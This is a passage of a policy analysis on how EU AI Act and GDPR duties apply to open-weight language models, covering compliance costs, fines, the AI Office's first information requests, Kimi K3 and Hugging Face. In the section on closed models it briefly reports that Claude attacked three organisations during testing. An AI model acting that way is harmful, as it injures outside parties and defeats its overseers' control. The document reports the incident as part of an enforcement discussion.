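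| After release | Watches for misuse and reports serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Incident log and reports |

Apertus is only a partial guide here. Its developers tested the model by hand on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons and found nothing that justified delaying its release. They did not train it to resist jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), because users can remove such training from open weights and operators can add their own filters. That was defensible for a model of Apertus's size and ability. Osprey's developers would also have to measure what a skilled attacker could do after retraining their model.

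The consortium also needs a date on which it could still decide not to publish. If the funders have already announced a launch, the people in charge of risk will be under pressure to approve it. The grant agreement could avoid this by counting a well-documented decision to keep the weights private as a successful result.

### Costs, staff and what projects can share

Training Apertus 70B took about 6 million hours of graphics processor (GPU) time, not counting restarts and failures. The team estimates that a repeat would take 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or nearly 9 million GPU-hours with overheads, and use about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the training would cost between $12 million and $18 million. The team did not pay this price because the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre provided the machines.

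At the same efficiency, Linnet would cost roughly $11 million to $16 million and Osprey $53 million to $79 million. Osprey could cost more than OpenEuroLLM's entire budget. The Swiss centre's machine, Alps, is among the ten most powerful in the world, and training Osprey would occupy all 10,752 of its GPUs for more than three months even without interruptions.

Staff costs are harder to establish. The Apertus report names about 100 people, but the list does not show how many hours anyone spent on compliance. Seventeen formed the core team, 25 worked on the pretraining data, and two of the advisers came from the law firm VISCHER. Many of the rest were probably students or academics with other work.

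Linnet would need roughly the equivalent of four full-time people for a year: a data protection lead, a copyright lawyer and two engineers for filtering and memorisation tests. At €100,000 each, they would cost €400,000, a few per cent of the value of the computing time. Osprey might need another ten people for evaluation, security and incidents, as well as outside evaluators. The cost would still be small relative to the computing time, but a public project may find it easier to win free computing time than money for a lawyer's salary.

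Projects can reduce these costs by sharing some of the work:

- **Code and documents.** The Apertus team has published its opt-out filters, toxicity classifiers and memorisation tests, and its training summary shows how to fill in the EU's template. Another project could rerun the opt-out filter with a newer date instead of writing its own.
- **Computing centres.** A centre that hosts several projects could draft one processor contract, run one secure store for unreleased weights and keep one copy of each filtered dataset.
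- **Evaluations.** Several consortia could pay for one specialist team to develop attacks and tests. Each provider would still have to test its own model and decide whether to release it.
- **The Code of Practice.** A provider can sign individual chapters, as xAI did with the one on safety and security. Linnet might sign only the copyright chapter, while Osprey would benefit from all three.

The Apertus project reported on an Open-Source LLM Builders Summit in September 2026, under the title "Blueprints for Global Collaboration", so some of this cooperation may already have begun. The legitimate-interest test is harder to share because it depends on what each controller wants the data for, so two projects can use the same form but each has to fill it in separately.

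### Whether compliance explains the gap to the frontier

Compliance explains little of the gap between Apertus and the best models. By Epoch AI's estimates, developers were already training closed models with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2025, about 15 times as much as Apertus used. Ignoring opt-outs would not have given the Swiss team more compute. Leading developers also spend heavily on reinforcement learning, which the first Apertus lacked.

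Compute explains only part of Apertus's lower scores. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, only slightly more than Apertus, and scored much higher. OLMo 2 32B beat Apertus on English knowledge and mathematics with less than a fifth of the compute. Compliance may be part of the reason, and the licence filter result suggests that it lowered Apertus's exam scores somewhat. But a far larger share of Apertus's training was also in languages other than English, and its developers suspect that they set too low a learning rate, which controls how strongly each batch of text changes the weights.

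*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), a companion study by Fan and colleagues, provides the best direct evidence on opt-outs. It compared 1.5-billion-parameter models trained with and without text from sites that had opted out. General knowledge hardly suffered, but the models did worse in specialised fields such as biomedicine when text from major publishers was excluded. A public project could therefore recover much of the loss by buying licences from a few scientific publishers, without needing an exemption from the law.

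These were small models, and opt-outs have probably become more common since January 2025. A more conclusive test would train the 8-billion-parameter Apertus twice on 15 trillion tokens, once with all the compliance filters and once without. By the usual formula, each run would take about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of what the large model needed. The team has published the code. The unfiltered model could not be released.

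## Whether the rules can be enforced on open models

The Apertus team, which works at public universities, set out to follow the rules. Enforcement is harder against developers who ignore the rules or are based where no EU authority can collect a fine. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which publish some of the strongest open models, are all based in China.

### What the Commission can do

The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the GPAI duties, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains. Since 2 August 2026, four articles of the AI Act have provided the enforcement powers:

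- Article 91 covers requests for documents and information.
- Article 92 covers evaluations of a model, including by independent experts, and access to it.
- Article 93 covers requests that a provider comply, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Article 101 covers fines of up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes a guide to the Act, the Commission may evaluate a model only if the provider's information was insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It may request that the provider reduce a risk only after an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern. It can fine providers for giving misleading answers, refusing access or ignoring requested measures, as well as for breaching the Act's main duties.

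The European Commission describes technical discussions with providers as its "first tool of choice" and may use its formal powers when discussions are not enough. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that an order under Article 93 usually follows a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

Open weights make evaluation easier because the AI Office can download them. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, spent weeks asking for access to Anthropic's closed model Mythos, according to the Centre for European Policy Studies commentary *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026). With an open model, the AI Office still has to ask the developer about training compute and data sources.

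The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes how businesses that build on a model can report its provider. People who work with a provider, presumably including a project's volunteers, can use a whistleblower tool. A blogger whose posts are in the training set has no equally direct route. The Future of Life Institute suggests that the blogger could complain to a national market surveillance authority, which can ask the Commission to act. The Institute accepts that this reading of the Act is untested.

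### A fine for a project without turnover

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure only when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a non-profit without turnover faces the same €15 million maximum as a company with €400 million in sales. For the twelve-person group in Ghent, that would be fifteen times its annual budget if it spends €1 million a year.

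Article 99, which covers the fines that national authorities impose, caps fines for small companies at the lower of the two amounts. Article 101 has no such rule for GPAI providers.

Actual fines can be far below the maximum. The Commission may fine only intentional or negligent breaches, and the fine must be proportionate and take into account how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Bankrupting the Ghent group over a late training summary would be hard to defend and would raise almost no money. Ordering the group to publish the summary would be more useful.

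Members of an informal group face more risk, because if a volunteer counts as the provider for having uploaded the model from a personal account, that person could be fined up to €15 million.

### Fines and authorities under the GDPR

| | AI Act duties for GPAI models | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Who enforces | The Commission, through the AI Office | National data protection authorities and courts |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 4% or €20 million, whichever is higher; 2% or €10 million for some duties |
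| Other measures | Require information, access or risk reduction; restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Limit or ban processing; order correction or erasure |
| Direct complaints | Businesses that build on the model | Anyone whose data the controller processes |

The GDPR sets a higher maximum fine for breaching its basic rules, such as by training without a legal basis, than for failing to carry out an impact assessment. Each member state decides whether its authority may fine public bodies, so a public university might face a fine in one country but not in another. People can also sue a controller for compensation.

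A project based in the EU mainly deals with its own country's data protection authority, even if it operates across borders. A controller with no EU establishment has no lead authority, so each national authority can act against it separately.

Collecting a fine abroad is difficult. Clearview AI, an American company, scraped billions of photos from the web for a face-recognition service. The French data protection authority fined it €20 million in 2022, then added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not shown that it was complying with the order issued alongside the first fine.

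Jurisdiction can be a problem too, because the GDPR covers controllers outside the EU only if they serve people there or monitor their behaviour. A Chinese company that runs a chatbot for Italians is plainly covered, but one that scrapes the web from China and only posts weights could argue that it neither serves nor monitors people in the EU.

### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to GPAI providers on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, says that they show the office expects providers to have:

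- checked whether their models are general-purpose or pose systemic risk
- drafted the necessary documentation
- appointed a representative
- signed the Code of Practice or complied with its three chapters in another way

Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission had contacted developers that had not published a training summary or had not answered its informal questions about copyright.

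The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security: how they prevent people or AI from stealing the model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they use outside safety advice, and how they monitor models after release. A developer of open weights could answer most of these questions but could say little about how people use downloaded copies. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

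The AI Office has few people for this work. The unit that uses the new powers had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for general-purpose AI supervision by 2030, in a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

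### Closed models first

The Commission's most visible cases concern closed models. They follow OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic's report that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests.

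In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

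These cases may also test whether the Act's research exclusions cover models that cause harm before release. They will be less useful for judging enforcement against open models, because OpenAI and Anthropic can change or withdraw models on their own servers and have large EU businesses to protect.

The Commission has not publicly named any open-weight developer it has approached. Euractiv asked Meta and Mistral, which have both published weights, but neither replied immediately. According to Constantin, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The Commission has questioned more than 30 companies about copyright, so at least one of them has probably published weights. But nobody outside the Commission can yet check whether Moonshot or DeepSeek received a request or answered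 one.

### DeepSeek in Italy

Critics argue that the rules mainly bind developers who would have complied anyway. CEPS uses DeepSeek as its main example. After the company's chatbot became popular in January 2025, investigations followed in 13 jurisdictions. Italy banned the app within 72 hours, but people could still download the weights, including from Hugging Face.

The Italian data protection authority asked the companies behind the chatbot what personal data they collected. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. The authority then ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data.

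The order therefore dealt with the data that people typed into DeepSeek's own service. Someone who ran the weights on a computer in Milan sent DeepSeek nothing, so there was no reason for the order to cover them. The case shows that banning an app doesn't remove the model behind it. It doesn't test the AI Act, because the order came six months before the Act's GPAI duties began to apply.

CEPS also argues that having a representative in the EU achieves little when nobody controls the copies of a model. A representative can still answer questions, supply documents and tell the developer what it must change in the next version. This helps enforce copyright and transparency rules, but it would not stop somebody from misusing a copy they already have.

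### Kimi K3 as a test case

Moonshot's Kimi K3 would be a better test of the AI Act than DeepSeek's R1, which has a grace period that K3 lacks. Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July 2026 (Chang, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*, 2026), six days before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. Reuters' *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026) reported Moonshot's claim that no open-weight system was larger.

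K3 probably does not qualify for the open-source exemption either, because businesses and other large-scale users need a commercial licence, according to *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026). Moonshot should therefore have an EU representative and keep the full technical documentation, unless it has clearly excluded the EU. K3's compute is also probably high enough for the systemic-risk duties to apply.

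The AI Office could begin by asking Moonshot for its compute estimate, training summary and risk assessment. Meanwhile, it could download K3 and test it without the company's help. The Commission could fine Moonshot for not answering, and could request that K3 be restricted or withdrawn if the tests showed a serious systemic risk.

Courts in the member states enforce Commission fines, but Chinese courts have no obligation to do so. If European companies owe Moonshot commercial licence fees for using K3, a national court might be able to seize those payments to cover a fine. That would depend on national law and on Moonshot having enough European customers.

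A withdrawal would harm people who use open models lawfully. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) points out that Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, as part of its defence after the July break-in. The commentary also argues that an American ban on Chinese models would leave everyone else free to use them. An EU ban would have the same weakness.

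### Cloud companies and business users

Supporters of enforcement can reply that the Commission's powers apply wherever a provider has its headquarters, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Many of the businesses that distribute and use foreign models are themselves in Europe.

Size makes some of these businesses easier to find. Stored at four bits each, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up

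2.8 × 10^12 × 4 / 8 = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes,

or 1.4 terabytes. Holding them in memory takes at least 18 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each, before allowing for the memory needed to process requests. Few people have that at home, so most European users would need a cloud provider or an employer with its own cluster. A much smaller model that fits on a laptop offers no such control point.

EU law already covers some of what these businesses do. A company that builds K3 into a recruitment tool will have high-risk duties for that tool, and under the GDPR it may have to check whether Moonshot trained the model lawfully. But a company that only hosts somebody else's model has no GPAI duties of its own under the AI Act, and an order to Moonshot would not automatically require every company with a copy of the model to stop using it.

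The United States is considering putting pressure on the companies that use models instead of on developers. The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that these models are already widely used in the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. The Commission would also have difficulty tracking use, because EU law has no general duty for companies to disclose which model they run.

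Pressure on businesses would work better for some duties than for others. If most European companies avoided models without a training summary, developers would have a commercial reason to publish one, even if a few companies still used models without one. Such pressure would do little to stop a group planning a cyberattack, which needs only one copy of a model and can run it on rented machines outside the EU. Enforcement after release is therefore a poor substitute for testing models for the most dangerous capabilities before release.

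### What already binds Hugging Face

CEPS wants the EU to impose obligations on hosting platforms, because most people download models through them. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers companies that store users' content, including those based outside the EU that offer their services there, so CEPS overstates when it describes Hugging Face as operating with "no regulatory mandate".

The DSA requires a hosting company to let people report illegal content and to decide on those reports carefully. The company must also explain to users why it has removed their content, and tell authorities what it has done about their orders. A host is not normally liable for content it doesn't know is illegal, but it can lose that protection if it finds out and does not act quickly. The DSA bars authorities from requiring a host to monitor everything its users upload.

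The DSA's definition of illegal content includes information that breaks EU law through its connection with an unlawful activity, but it is less clear when this would include a model. A provider that fails to publish its training summary breaks the AI Act, though the weights themselves may be lawful. The argument for removal would be stronger if the Commission had requested the model's withdrawal, or if the weights reproduced somebody's home address.

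In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the DSA, because it sent users' data to China unlawfully. The companies then had to decide whether to remove it from their stores. A rightsholder or regulator could send Hugging Face a comparable notice about a model.

The GDPR may go further. In *Russmedia* (2025), the Court of Justice considered an advertisement on a Romanian classifieds site that falsely said a woman offered sexual services and included her photos and phone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had copied it. The Court held that the site's operator was a controller for the personal data in the advertisement and could not rely on the protection for hosts to avoid its GDPR duties. The operator had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing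 them.

If the same reasoning applied to models, Hugging Face might have to check weights for sensitive data before users could download them. However, there are good reasons to treat the two cases differently. The Court emphasised that the site's terms let it use the advertisements for its own commercial purposes. A site can also check an advertisement by reading it, whereas finding memorised data in a model takes extensive testing, which would be unrealistic for millions of repositories.

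A narrower duty would be more practical. Platforms could check whether providers of the largest models had published a training summary, and block EU downloads after a formal withdrawal request. Few models would need checking. People could still use mirrors or torrents, but ordinary companies would have less reason to take that risk. But if the duties were too broad, developers might move their files to hosts that ignore EU authorities, and the Commission would lose a platform that cooperates.

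### What would settle the dispute

The Commission's August requests could provide the quickest evidence. Researchers could check how many developers without a training summary publish one over the next year, and compare open-weight developers in China with closed and open developers elsewhere. If the Commission named the recipients, researchers could also check whether the requests prompted developers to publish.

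A first decision against an open-weight provider would test the stronger powers. K3 is an obvious candidate, though a provider with little business in Europe would be the harder test. Judging the decision's effect would require knowing whether the company changed its model or documents, whether it paid any fine, and whether European platforms and cloud companies stopped offering the weights. Hugging Face download counts would not be enough, because users might have moved to another source.

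In such a case, the AI Office would also have to establish facts without relying entirely on the developer. Uuk reports that The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain have urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about compute and evaluations. When a model's weights are open, the office can repeat the evaluations itself. It would still need another source to check how much compute the developer had used, such as a whistleblower or records from a computing centre.
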